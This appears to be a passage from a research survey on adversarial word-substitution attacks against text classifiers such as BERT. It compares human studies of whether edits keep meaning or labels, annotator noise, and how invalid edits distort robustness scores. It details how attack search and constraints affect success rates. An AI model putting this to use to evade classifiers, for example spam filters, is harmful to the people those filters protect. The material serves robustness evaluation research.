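A change that preserves a text's meaning also preserves its label, but the label can stay the same even when the meaning changes, because many meanings share one label. "The plot is dull" and "The plot is offensive" are different complaints, but both are negative. If a program changes "win" to "defeat" in a football report, it reverses the meaning, but a topic classifier should still label the report as sport.

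Negation can have the same effect. One of Moradi and Samwald's edits turned "What planet is known as the 'red' planet?" into "What planet is not known as the 'red' planet?" The edit changes the correct answer but not the label, because the dataset labels questions by type and both versions ask for the name of a planet.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked crowdworkers only about meaning. They showed the workers word substitutions that four attacks had made in news articles and Yelp reviews, either as a pair of words or within a short stretch of text. When the substitution appeared in text, workers rated the claim "In general, the change preserves the meaning of the text fragment" from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), following an approach that Morris and colleagues used in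 2020.

| Attack | Average rating in context (1–7) | Substitutions rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

A rating of 5 means "somewhat agree", so workers rejected most substitutions even by a lenient standard. PWWS takes its replacements from a dictionary of synonyms, and its average rating fell from 3.83 for isolated word pairs to 2.70 in context. Many of its synonyms apparently fit a different sense of the word.

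An attack usually replaces several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how many complete attacks preserve the meaning. If $q$ is the share of substitutions that do so and $p(i)$ is the share of attacks that change exactly $i$ words, then

$$P(\text{meaning preserved}) \approx \sum_{i} p(i)\, q^{\,i}.$$

With TextFooler's $q = 0.24$, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of preserving the meaning. The chance falls to about 6% for two words and about 1% for three. Averaged over all successful attacks, the estimated chance was around 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE. Hauser and colleagues concluded that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed don't preserve meaning.

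This figure is calculated, since the workers never judged a complete edited text. The calculation assumes that the substitutions are independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, but argue that the estimate if anything errs in the attacks' favor, because people become less willing to accept a sentence as more of its words change.

The 4% estimate for TextFooler concerns meaning, while the 85.9% that Dyrmishi and colleagues measured for the same attack concerns labels, so the two figures don't contradict each other. Results for meaning and labels also differed within the Dyrmishi study. Participants rated the preservation of meaning at 2.11 on average, close to the answer "somehow", yet 71.86% of the answers gave the original label. PWWS and the Kuleshov attack had the same average meaning rating, 2.09, but their label results were 12 points apart.

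Whether an edit must preserve a text's meaning or only its label depends on what the test is for. Hauser and colleagues test attacks against their developers' claim that the edits preserve meaning, and most attacks fail. They also argue that the attacks succeed mainly because they feed the model poor data, and that BERT is more robust than the success rates suggest. The ratings alone don't establish this. If an edit changes what a negative review complains about, the review is still negative, and a classifier that labels it "positive" is wrong. To argue that the classifier was not wrong, one would have to show that the edit changed the correct label or left the text without a clear one.

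For someone who writes spam or fake news, preserving the label may not be enough. An edited advertisement that still reads as spam but no longer names the product is useless to the spammer. Dyrmishi and colleagues similarly argue that fake news has to convey the false claim and look as if a person wrote it.

### Why the same attack gets different results

The studies differ in almost every part of their design:

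| Study | Edited texts | Readers and counting rule | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | nine attacks, reviews of up to 50 words | 378 people, share of single answers | positive or negative? | 71.9% kept the label (88.8% for unedited texts) |
| Asthana and colleagues | twelve attacks, sentiment and abuse | five per text, median | how positive or toxic, 1–5? | 67.6% kept the label |
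| Mozes and colleagues | human edits and four attacks, IMDB reviews | about 3.5 per text, mean | how positive, 1–5? | 58% (human) and 82–93% (programs) kept the label |
| Moradi and Samwald, milder edits | random errors, five tasks | 20 people, average | understandable, with the same meaning? | 94% yes |
| Moradi and Samwald, riskier edits | random deletions, synonyms, negations, reordering | the same design | meaningful and consistent with the label? | 39% yes, 12% new label, 49% meaningless |
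| Hauser and colleagues | single substitutions from four attacks | crowdworkers, mean | does the change preserve the meaning, 1–7? | 3–24% rated above 5 |

Four attacks appear in three of these studies, which makes a direct comparison possible. The figures are the percentages of labels preserved:

| Attack | Dyrmishi and colleagues, short reviews | Asthana and colleagues, SST-2 | Asthana and colleagues, IMDB | Mozes and colleagues, IMDB |
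|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 43 | 41 | 93 |
| Faster genetic attack | 84.2 | 48 | 57 | 86 |
| PSO | 63.5 | 52 | 49 | 82 |
| BAE | 55.4 | 31 | 45 | 82 |

TextFooler preserved 41% of labels on IMDB reviews in one study and 93% in another. Chance explains some of this 52-point gap, since Asthana and colleagues rated at most 45 IMDB texts per attack, but the gap is too large to be chance alone. The two teams also attacked different models and selected their reviews separately, and the rules for counting a label as preserved probably matter too.

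Suppose an attack edits a positive review and five readers rate the result 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4. The median is 3, so the label is lost under Asthana and colleagues' rule. The mean is 3.2, so the review is still positive under Mozes and colleagues' rule. In a forced choice, the two readers who gave a 3 would have to choose "positive" or "negative", so two to four of the five answers would be "positive". If one of the 4s were a 3, the mean would be exactly 3 and Mozes and colleagues would drop the review.

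Majority voting can change the results even when there is no middle option. If each reader independently has a 72% chance of giving any edited text its original label, 72% of single answers match that label, but a majority of five readers matches it 86% of the time. If instead 72% of the texts clearly keep their original label and the rest have clearly changed, both figures are 72%. A share of single answers, such as the one Dyrmishi and colleagues report, therefore can't be compared directly with a share of majority votes.

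The studies also differ in their chance levels. With two options, random answers match the original label half the time. On the five-point scale with a median of five ratings, random ratings would preserve only about 32% of positive or negative labels. A result of 50% is therefore at chance in a two-option study but well above chance on the five-point scale.

Text length matters because a long review usually expresses its verdict more than once. One IMDB review in the study by Mozes and colleagues called its film one of the "dullest" the writer had ever seen. TextFooler changed the word to "neatest", which makes that sentence positive. Readers still gave the edited review an average of 1.0, the most negative score possible, presumably because the rest of it was clearly negative. If that sentence had been the whole review, the edit would have reversed its label.

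Longer texts don't always have a higher survival rate, however. Asthana and colleagues found nearly the same rate for IMDB reviews, which average 231 words, as for SST-2 texts, which average 19. Xu and colleagues suggest that the kind of review also matters, because film reviews contain a lot of description, which can make the writer's opinion ambiguous, whereas restaurant reviews rely on plain words such as "awesome" and "awful".

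How researchers present the edit also affects the answers. Hauser and colleagues expect that people asked whether two long documents are similar will mostly say yes, because few will bother to look for the changed words, so they highlighted the change. The instructions also need care. In the first trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit into the same sentences. Hauser and colleagues then added a note to explain the difference.

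Participants who know the original may also judge differently from those who see only the edited text. In Moradi and Samwald's study, readers could use the original to work out the intended meaning of a damaged sentence. Dyrmishi and colleagues hid the original during labelling, so their participants were closer to the position of a classifier that receives only the edited text.

None of the studies in the tables tested edits by a modern large language model. BAE, BERT-Attack and CLARE use language models, but only to fill in one word at a time, and nobody can instruct them to keep a review negative. So their poor results don't predict how well a current model would preserve labels when it rewrites a whole sentence. The 2026 human check of *Brittlebench* doesn't settle this either, because most of its texts were exam questions.

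## When a changed answer is a changed label

People disagree about the sentiment of unedited reviews, and sometimes with their own earlier answers. The rate of this disagreement is the noise floor. A reader who calls a review positive and an edited version of it negative may therefore be responding to the edit, or may simply be inconsistent. Changed answers are evidence that edits changed labels only if they occur more often than the noise floor predicts.

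### Two panels, one text

Suppose 60% of all readers would call a certain review positive, and a researcher asks five of them at random. The probability that at least three say "positive" is

$$M = \binom{5}{3}0.6^3\,0.4^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.6^4\,0.4 + 0.6^5 = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 \approx 0.683.$$

If a second panel of five reads the same review, the two majorities disagree when one is positive and the other negative:

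$$2M(1-M) = 2 \times 0.683 \times 0.317 \approx 0.43.$$

For a review that 90% of readers would call positive, $M$ is 0.991 and the majorities disagree only about 2% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other panels.

| Readers who would say "positive" | One reader per panel | Three | Five | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 48% | 46% | 43% | 4% |
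| 70% | 42% | 34% | 27% | under 1% |
| 80% | 32% | 19% | 11% | under 1% |
| 90% | 18% | 5% | 2% | under 1% |

A researcher who gives the original to one panel and the edited version to another would therefore find a "changed label" in 43% of reviews with 60% support, even if the edit had no effect. If the edit reversed the majority by moving support from 60% to 40%, the panels would disagree 57% of the time. With five readers per panel, it is hard to tell these cases apart on any single text.

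A small share of borderline texts can also account for most disagreements between panels. If 80% of the texts in a test set have 90% support and the rest have 60%, two panels will disagree on about 10% of the set, and 86% of those disagreements will be on the texts with 60% support.

The calculation treats every answer as an independent draw, with a fixed probability for each text. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses the same assumption to model annotators. The assumption fails if annotators confer, or if the same people label both versions of a text and remember their first answer.

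### One person, two answers

*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) measured how often people repeat their own answers. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled 200 texts, 50 from each of four tasks, and labelled them again two weeks later.

| Task | Same person, two weeks apart | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 69.2% agreed | 63.6% agreed |
| Entailment | 72.6% | 58.6% |
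| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Whether a word refers to something | 80.5% | 76.2% |

In the sentiment task, two people gave different labels 36.4% of the time, and one person changed their own answer 30.8% of the time. Asking one person twice would therefore have produced most of the same disagreement. So if someone labels a review and then labels an edited version two weeks later, a new answer is weak evidence that the edit changed the sentiment. The rates for ordinary reviews are probably lower, because Abercrombie and colleagues chose texts that earlier annotators had disagreed on. The use of three labels, and possibly some inattentive workers, may also have raised the rates.

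Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that repeat answers would also show why a text divides readers. If readers disagree with each other but each sticks to their own answer, the text may be a matter of opinion. If they also change their own answers, it may be ambiguous or difficult. To test this, two researchers sorted the texts into "subjective", "ambiguous" and "straightforward". They rarely agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.11 on the sentiment texts), and their final categories did not predict the agreement rates. Repeat annotation can measure the noise floor, but this experiment gives no reason to trust it to show why readers disagree.

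Majority votes are steadier than individual answers. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, had 22 bilingual people label 96 texts as hateful or not, twice, at least two weeks apart. Individuals repeated their answer 74.5% of the time, and the majority label stayed the same for 88.4% of the texts. About one in nine majority labels changed without any adversarial edit, even though the same people voted both times. Half of the texts were translated between English and German for the second round, but people were no less consistent on those.

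The noise floor depends heavily on the task. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one expert analysed the grammar of formulaic medieval Latin and, when the same wording came up again weeks or months later, made the same decision at least 99% of the time. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), a reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the function of each. Over runs at least five weeks apart, the reader's segment boundaries were fairly stable (kappa 0.47 to 0.73), but the labels were not (0.17 to 0.29), even though the reader had invented them. Each study followed only one person. Judging the sentiment of a lukewarm review is probably closer to interpreting a myth than to parsing a Latin formula.

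Timing can also affect a comparison. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.98 for the sentiment of tweets that all the annotators labelled within a minute of each other, and 33 points less when their labels were more than a day apart. The long gaps were concentrated in later batches, when the annotators were under academic pressure, so time may not be the cause. Still, if a study compares new answers on edited texts with a dataset's old labels, the two may differ for reasons other than the edits. Collecting new answers on the originals during the same period would avoid this problem.

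Few researchers collect repeat answers. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 NLP papers and found 56 that reported how consistently annotators agreed with themselves.

### Flips and toss-ups

Dyrmishi and colleagues also asked participants about unedited reviews, so their main result can be corrected for how often people disagree with the dataset's labels on unedited text. Participants gave the dataset's label to 88.78% of unedited texts and 71.86% of edited ones.

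Suppose every text has a clear label and readers get it wrong 11.22% of the time, whether or not the text has been edited. Let $f$ be the share of edited texts whose label flipped to the opposite one. On a flipped text, a reader matches the dataset label only by mistake, so

$$0.8878(1-f) + 0.1122f = 0.7186, \qquad f = \frac{0.8878-0.7186}{0.8878-0.1122} \approx 0.22.$$

Under this model, about 22% of the labels flipped. Subtracting one match rate from the other gives 17%, which is too low because some readers of flipped texts choose the old label by accident. The sampling error is about three points either way.

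Now suppose that no label flipped, but a share $t$ of the edited texts became toss-ups that readers label "positive" half the time. Then

$$0.8878(1-t) + 0.5t = 0.7186, \qquad t = \frac{0.8878-0.7186}{0.8878-0.5} \approx 0.44.$$

This fits the two published figures equally well, as does any mixture in which $f + t/2 \approx 0.22$, such as 10% flips and 24% toss-ups. But the consequences for a model's score are very different, because a model that changes its answer on a flipped text is right, while on a toss-up no single answer is clearly right or wrong.

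Both calculations rest on three assumptions:

- Readers make mistakes equally often on edited and unedited texts that have a clear label, and equally often in both directions.
- Every edited text keeps its label, flips or splits readers evenly, with nothing in between.
- The unedited texts were about as easy to label as the originals of the edited ones.

The last assumption is reasonable, because Dyrmishi and colleagues took both groups from the same collection of attacked reviews. The assumption about equal mistakes is harder to defend. Participants rated the clarity of edited texts at 2.60 out of 4 on average, compared with 3.44 for unedited ones. If awkward wording only raised readers' error rate from 11% to 28% on every text, the match rate would also be 71.86%, even though no label had flipped and no text had become an even toss-up.

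A second reader for each edited text would help to separate these explanations, because they predict different rates of agreement between readers:

| Explanation | Answers matching the dataset label | Two readers of the same edited text agree |
|---|---|---|
| 22% of labels flipped | 72% | 80% |
| 44% of texts became toss-ups | 72% | 67% |
| Readers made more mistakes on every text | 72% | 60% |

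If labels flipped, for instance, two readers would still agree whenever both were right or both were wrong, which happens with probability $0.8878^2 + 0.1122^2 \approx 0.80$. The comparison also requires two readers for each unedited text, because some of the 11% may come from wrong dataset labels, and two careful readers would agree with each other about those.

The study can't provide these figures for most texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues collected 1,656 answers in the labelling task for a pool of 3,168 edited texts, so most texts had one reader or none.

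Their results for individual attacks do give a hint. The table applies both calculations to five of the nine attacks.

| Attack | Matching the dataset label | Clarity (1–4) | Flips, if no toss-ups | Toss-ups, if no flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.72 | 4% | 7% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.26 | 18% | 36% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 2.34 | 33% | 65% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 2.64 | 43% | 86% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 2.88 | 43% | 86% |

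Unreadable text does not appear to be the main cause of low match rates. PWWS produced the least clear texts of the nine attacks but had a match rate of 74.8%, while CLARE's texts were clearer than average and had a match rate of only 55.4%. This makes label flips more plausible for CLARE, although readers can also disagree about a clear sentence such as "The acting is adequate." Dyrmishi and colleagues published the individual answers, so someone could check whether readers who found a text very clear still rejected its original label.

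### Data that could tell them apart

The most useful addition would be to have many readers label each text. Ten readers would split 6–4 or 5–5 on about 66% of texts where each reader is equally likely to choose either label, but on only about 2% of texts where each reader has an 89% chance of choosing the clear label. A text whose label had changed would usually get eight or more votes for the new label.

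Researchers also need readers' answers on both the original and the edited version of each text. If readers split 5–5 on an edited review, the edit may have made a clear label ambiguous, or readers may have split 5–5 on the original too. Different people should read the two versions, so that nobody's answer to one affects their answer to the other.

An "unclear" option would separate readers who are guessing from readers who have a definite opinion. It would miss borderline texts that divide confident readers, such as a review that five readers are sure is positive and five are sure is negative. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators could choose several NLI labels at once but chose only one in 83% of their responses. Much of the variation in labels came from people who each settled on one answer but disagreed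 with each other. The variation appeared even on items that earlier annotators had labelled unanimously, which the researchers had meant to use as quality checks.

### Confirming a label and choosing one

The wording of the question can make a borderline text look clear-cut. A researcher could ask readers to choose between "positive" and "negative", or show them the label "positive" and ask whether it is correct. Suppose six of ten readers would choose "positive" for a lukewarm review and four would choose "negative", but three of those four think "positive" is also defensible. Nine of the ten may then confirm the label when asked whether it is correct, although their opinions of the review are the same.

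Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) used the confirming form in *NLP Verification*. They wanted to prove mathematically that a classifier gives the same answer throughout a region around a sentence. Such a proof is useful only if the edited sentences that define the region have the same label as the original. Two annotators checked 290 pairs of original and edited sentences from two datasets. One, R-U-A-Robot, mixes questions asking a chatbot whether it is human with other sentences, and the other contains medical and non-medical queries.

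The annotators saw the label and answered "Yes, the label is correct", "No, the label is incorrect" or "Unsure". They usually said yes:

| Dataset and type of edit | Pairs | Annotator 1: yes | Annotator 2: yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot, character and word edits | 110 | 88% | 85% |
| R-U-A-Robot, rephrased by a language model | 50 | 78% | 70% |
| Medical, character and word edits | 80 | 90% | 98% |
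| Medical, rephrased by a language model | 50 | 88% | 74% |

Yet the annotators' scores for individual pairs did not match closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. Casadio and colleagues conclude that the annotators may have disagreed about which sentences kept their label.

The percentages limit how large that disagreement can be. Annotator 1 withheld a "yes" from 38 of the 290 pairs and annotator 2 from 46. If annotator 2's 46 pairs included all 38 of annotator 1's, at least one annotator had doubts about 46 pairs. If the two sets did not overlap, the number is 84. So between 16% and 29% of the pairs lacked a unanimous "yes", and a researcher who wanted to remove them would need to know which they were.

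The low correlation doesn't prove that the annotators seriously disagreed, however. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, discusses how an uneven mix of labels affects measures of agreement, and here almost every answer was "yes". The coding may also have affected the result. Casadio and colleagues coded "yes" as 1, "no" as 2 and "unsure" as 3. If they calculated the correlation from those numbers, "yes" and "unsure" counted as further apart than "yes" and "no". They also acknowledge that the labels in R-U-A-Robot are themselves ambiguous, and that the two annotators agreed more than chance would predict.

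One pair shows why asking annotators about meaning can't replace asking them about the label. Both sentences started from the premise that a computer can feel. The question in the original was whether this makes "you" a computer or a human, and in the edited version it was whether this makes "it" a machine or a person. Both annotators rated the meanings as very similar, but neither accepted the label. Changing "you" to "it" turned a question about the chatbot into a question about computers in general.

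The language model that rephrased the sentences was Vicuna-13b, an early open chatbot, so its results don't show how well current models preserve labels.

### Do attacks seek out borderline texts?

Because attack programs stop as soon as the model's answer changes, the final text often lies just past the model's boundary between labels. If people also find such texts hard to label, successful attacks will contain more borderline texts than a random sample of edits would.

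Suppose a program makes 1,000 edits, and 100 of them produce borderline texts, which human readers disagree about. The model changes its answer on 50 of those 100 and on 90 of the other 900. Borderline texts then make up 36% of the successful attacks (50 of 140) but only 10% of all the edited texts. If the model had changed its answer equally often on both kinds of text, the share would have stayed at 10%. The argument therefore depends on models tending to be uncertain about the same texts as people.

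*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* describes one way to measure this link. If a share $p_d$ of people would label text $d$ positive, and the model predicts a share $\hat{p}_d$, the measure is the correlation across texts between

$$p_d(1-p_d) \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{p}_d(1-\hat{p}_d).$$

Both quantities are largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. A model can do well on this measure even if its predicted shares are wrong, as long as it is most uncertain about the texts that divide people most, which is all the selection argument requires.

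*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) provides some of the best evidence for the argument. It uses AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of texts and removes the test items that most of them get right. Across 18 models, a disproportionate number of the remaining items had low annotator agreement. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% on the items left after filtering with the strongest model.

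AFLite selects existing texts without editing them, so the result only partly applies to attacks. It also keeps items where the classifiers' answers differ from the dataset label. Some of these items may be mislabeled, in which case the classifiers were right and uncertainty was unwarranted.

Direct comparisons of human and model uncertainty give mixed results. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) groups texts by how strongly a language model's probability is concentrated on particular labels. In one dataset, people agreed most about the texts where the probability was most concentrated, for every model. The pattern was less regular for the groups in between, and the strength of the link varied across models and datasets. Falk and Lapesa (2025) found that complex text made both people and trained classifiers less certain when they labelled moral values. But *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion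 Uncertainty* (2026), which describes their work, found that language models did not capture uncertainty about emotions. The link may therefore be stronger for some tasks than for others.

Attacks can also succeed on text whose label is still clear to people. A classifier can fail on "amateirish" because of the misspelling, while most readers would still recognise the insult. For TextFooler and three other attacks, Dyrmishi and colleagues found no significant difference between the match rates of edited and unedited reviews, although every edited review had fooled the model. This is evidence against a strong selection effect from those edits. It doesn't rule out selection among the originals, because the unedited reviews apparently came from successful attacks too. If borderline reviews are easier to attack, both groups would contain too many of them, and the 88.78% would be lower than the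 rate for typical reviews.

Mozes and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They found that edits that fooled a classifier preserved a review's sentiment less often than edits that failed. Their averages don't show whether the sentiment had become borderline or had reversed. A better test would compare successful and failed edits of the same reviews, with the same number of words changed, and have at least ten people label each version. If the selection argument is right, the successful edits should produce more close splits, such as 6–4 or 5–5.

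## How invalid and ambiguous items distort robustness scores

An attack success rate counts every edited text on which the model's answer changed. If some of those texts have a new correct label, or no clear label, the rate overstates how often the attack fooled the model. Researchers can roughly estimate the overstatement by having people label a sample of the edited texts, although unclear texts make the estimate a range instead of a single figure.

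### Correcting a success rate

Suppose a model labels 100 reviews correctly and an attack changes its answer on 80 of them, a success rate of 80%. Readers then check the 80 edited reviews. Half of these (40) keep their original label, 20% (16) now have the opposite label, and 30% (24) are unclear. Only the 40 are certainly valid adversarial examples. If the tester also counts the unclear reviews, there are 64. In general, if a share $k$ of the successes keep their label and a share $u$ are unclear,

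$$\text{success rate} \times k \;\le\; \text{valid rate} \;\le\; \text{success rate} \times (k + u).$$

In this example, the valid rate is between 40% and 64%.

Accuracy under attack is also higher than the reported 20%. The model's new answer is correct on the 16 reviews whose label was reversed, so accuracy is at least 36%. It is 60% if the tester doesn't count answers on unclear reviews as errors.

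This correction can only raise the model's robustness score, because it applies only to the attack's successes. On the other 20 reviews, the model kept its answer through every edit the attack tried. If one of those edits reversed the correct label, the model was wrong to keep its answer, but the test counted this as robustness.

### How a better model can score worse

Copied labels also affect comparisons between models. Suppose two models label the same 100 edited reviews. The edits reversed the correct label for 30 reviews and left it unchanged for the other 70. Model A labels the edited reviews accurately, while Model B seldom changes its answer after an edit.

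| | Correct on the 70 unchanged labels | Correct on the 30 reversed labels | Score with copied labels | Score with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 63 | 27 | 66% | 90% |
| Model B | 60 | 6 | 84% | 66% |

With copied labels, the test marks Model A wrong on the 27 reviews where it noticed that the sentiment had changed. It marks Model B right on the 24 where it didn't notice. Let $v$ be the share of texts that keep their label, $a$ a model's accuracy on those texts, and $b$ its accuracy on the rest. With two labels, the score is

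$$v\,a + (1-v)(1-b).$$

A perfect model has $a = b = 1$ and scores $v$, which is 70% here. Any model that scores higher must be wrong about some of the reversed reviews. Even a few wrong labels can make the ranking wrong. If only 6% of the labels had changed, Model B would still score higher, given the same values of $a$ and $b$ for each model.

Unclear reviews also favour Model B, because only the original label counts as correct. The certified digit model got a high robustness score even though it kept its answer on images that people read as a different digit.

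### Four constraints on an edit

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) measured how much attack success rates depend on the quality of the edits. They define a successful attack as an edit that fools the model and satisfies a set of constraints, which they group into four kinds.

- **Semantics:** the meaning must stay the same, which rules out "a winter's day".
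- **Grammaticality:** the edit must not add grammatical errors, such as "Shall I compares thee".
- **Overlap:** the edit may change only a limited number of characters, which rules out heavy misspelling.
- **Non-suspicion:** readers must not suspect that someone altered the text, as they might with "Am I gonna compare thee".

The constraints that matter depend on the attacker's purpose. A plagiarist who wants to fool a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar. Someone who distributes an illegally copied document needn't worry about suspicion, because readers know it has been altered and don't mind.

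None of the four constraints explicitly requires the label to stay the same. Morris and colleagues rely on the semantics constraint to preserve it, but they point out this can fail. If the task is to classify text as modern or Shakespearean English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the label.

Morris and colleagues then tested TextFooler and the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues. For each attack and dataset, ten crowdworkers compared each of 100 successful edits with the original. The workers rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues required an average of at least 4. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70.

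Earlier researchers often asked people how similar the two texts were. Morris and colleagues consider that question too lenient, because people may call two sentences similar if most of the words match. Even when asked the clearer question, the workers often disagreed with each other. On average, the most popular of the five answers got only about five of the ten votes.

TextFooler also failed the other checks. A grammar checker found more errors in the new text than in the original for half of its edits. People shown a mix of original and edited film reviews correctly identified which were which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

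### Stricter thresholds

Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search procedure but made its constraints stricter, and called the result TFAdjusted. TextFooler accepts a substitute word if its vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original word's. They raised this minimum to 0.9, chosen after asking people which substitutions preserve meaning. They also required a similarity of at least 0.98 between whole passages and rejected edits that added grammatical errors.

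| Dataset | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (sentences from film reviews) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Of the three constraints, the word threshold had the largest effect. When Morris and colleagues removed only that one, success on IMDB went back up to 87.1%. Removing only the passage threshold raised it to 45.0%, and removing only the grammar check raised it to 15.0%.

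Differences in constraints can also make one attack look better than another. Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for the genetic attack. But TextFooler required a word similarity of only 0.5, compared with 0.75 for the genetic attack. Morris and colleagues ran both search procedures on the MR sentences under the same constraints:

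| Search procedure | Success with TextFooler's constraints | Success with strict constraints |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 91.1% | 10.6% |
| Genetic attack | 95.0% | 12.0% |

The genetic search was slightly more successful under both sets of constraints, although it needed at least 40 times as many queries to the model. TextFooler's reported advantage therefore came from its looser constraints. (The paper gives TextFooler's success on MR as 86.6% in one table and 91.1% in another, without explaining the difference.)

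### Valid edits that strict thresholds remove

A strict threshold also blocks edits that readers would accept, so the fall from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB doesn't mean that every attack it eliminated was invalid. Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen attacks on MR sentences, of which TextFooler succeeded on nine and TFAdjusted on one.

Some of the blocked edits were clearly invalid. One changed "a story powerful enough" to "a story pompous enough", and another changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals". But the thresholds also blocked a change from "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which hardly affects the reviewer's verdict.

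Applying constraints during the search also gives a different result from discarding invalid edits afterwards. In one of the ten sentences, TextFooler changed "clever bits" to "clever smithereens" and stopped because the model's answer had changed. The stricter attack couldn't use "smithereens", so it continued and found "clever traits", which also changed the answer. A tester who ran only TextFooler and discarded its invalid edit would have concluded that the attack had found nothing. A success rate corrected by discarding invalid edits can therefore underestimate how easily an attacker could fool the model.

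The thresholds require edits to preserve meaning, but many edits that change a review's meaning leave its label intact. One of the earlier human studies estimated that 41% of TextFooler's successful edits to IMDB reviews kept their label, and another estimated 93%. If those shares applied to the 85.0%, the valid rate would be 35% or 79%. Those studies used different models and reviews, so neither rate is a proper estimate, but both are far above 13.9%.

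Morris and colleagues conclude that models are "relatively robust to current synonym substitution attacks" if edits must preserve meaning and grammar. Their data support this for the attacks and thresholds they tested, but not for attackers who only need the edited text to keep its true label. They acknowledge that some attackers may need fewer or looser constraints.

### Training on copied labels

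In adversarial training, developers add edited texts to a model's training data, usually with the original labels. If an edit changes "powerful" to "pompous" and the label stays "positive", the model learns to give less weight to the difference between the two words. This would count as an improvement on a robustness test that also keeps the original labels.

Morris and colleagues attacked all 9,595 sentences in the MR training set. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted produced 825. They added each set separately to the original training data and trained BERT on the result, repeating this with five random starting points. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary test sentences, while TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. The TextFooler set was about nine times as large, so the quality of the examples may not be the only cause of the difference.

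Neither set made the models significantly more robust to either attack, although Jin and colleagues had reported that training on TextFooler's examples helped. Morris and colleagues found that robustness varied considerably between training runs, and suggested that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model of each kind and seen a chance improvement.

The damage may not show in ordinary accuracy. When Chen and colleagues trained BERT on random synonym swaps, its accuracy on unedited MNLI pairs barely changed, from 84.0% to 83.8%, but it became more likely to ignore antonyms. Training on smaller batches of examples made the model even harder to fool with synonyms and even more likely to ignore antonyms. They suggest that the model may have overfitted to the synonym edits.

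They didn't relabel the synonym edits, so their experiment can't show how much of the effect came from wrong labels. The digit experiment by Rauter and colleagues isolated the effect of the labels by using the same altered images with copied labels and with human ones, and the copied labels did far more damage. The equivalent experiment for text would train one model on edited texts with copied labels and another on the same texts with labels from a panel.

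### Adversarial GLUE

Benchmark creators can instead check the labels before scoring any model. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Adversarial GLUE* for five tasks from GLUE, a widely used collection of language tests. The tasks are sentiment analysis (SST-2), judging whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP), and three forms of NLI (MNLI, RTE and QNLI). The researchers generated and filtered most of the items in five steps.

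1. **Attack.** Eight attack programs, five that edit words and three that rewrite sentences, tried to fool three models based on BERT and RoBERTa.
2. **Check transfer.** The researchers dropped an edited text that had fooled one of the models unless it also fooled the other two.
3. **Limit the edit.** They dropped word-level edits that changed more than 15% of the words. For sentence-level attacks, they kept the texts most similar to their originals.
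4. **Check agreement.** Five crowdworkers labelled each remaining text, and at least four had to agree. To qualify, workers had labelled at least 85% of a batch of 20 unedited texts correctly.
5. **Check the label.** The majority label had to match the original.

On SST-2, the average success rate of the eight attacks was 63.48% before filtering and 6.47% afterwards. Agreement between the crowdworkers rose:

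| Task | Fleiss' kappa, unedited texts | Edited texts, before curation | Edited texts, after curation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| MNLI | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| RTE | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| QNLI | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| QQP | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

The low figures before curation are strong evidence that many edited texts were hard to label, since qualified workers agreed much more often on unedited texts. The rise after curation is weaker evidence that the remaining texts are clear, because dropping every text on which fewer than four people agree raises kappa even if they are not. A new panel would have to label the remaining texts to test whether they are clear.

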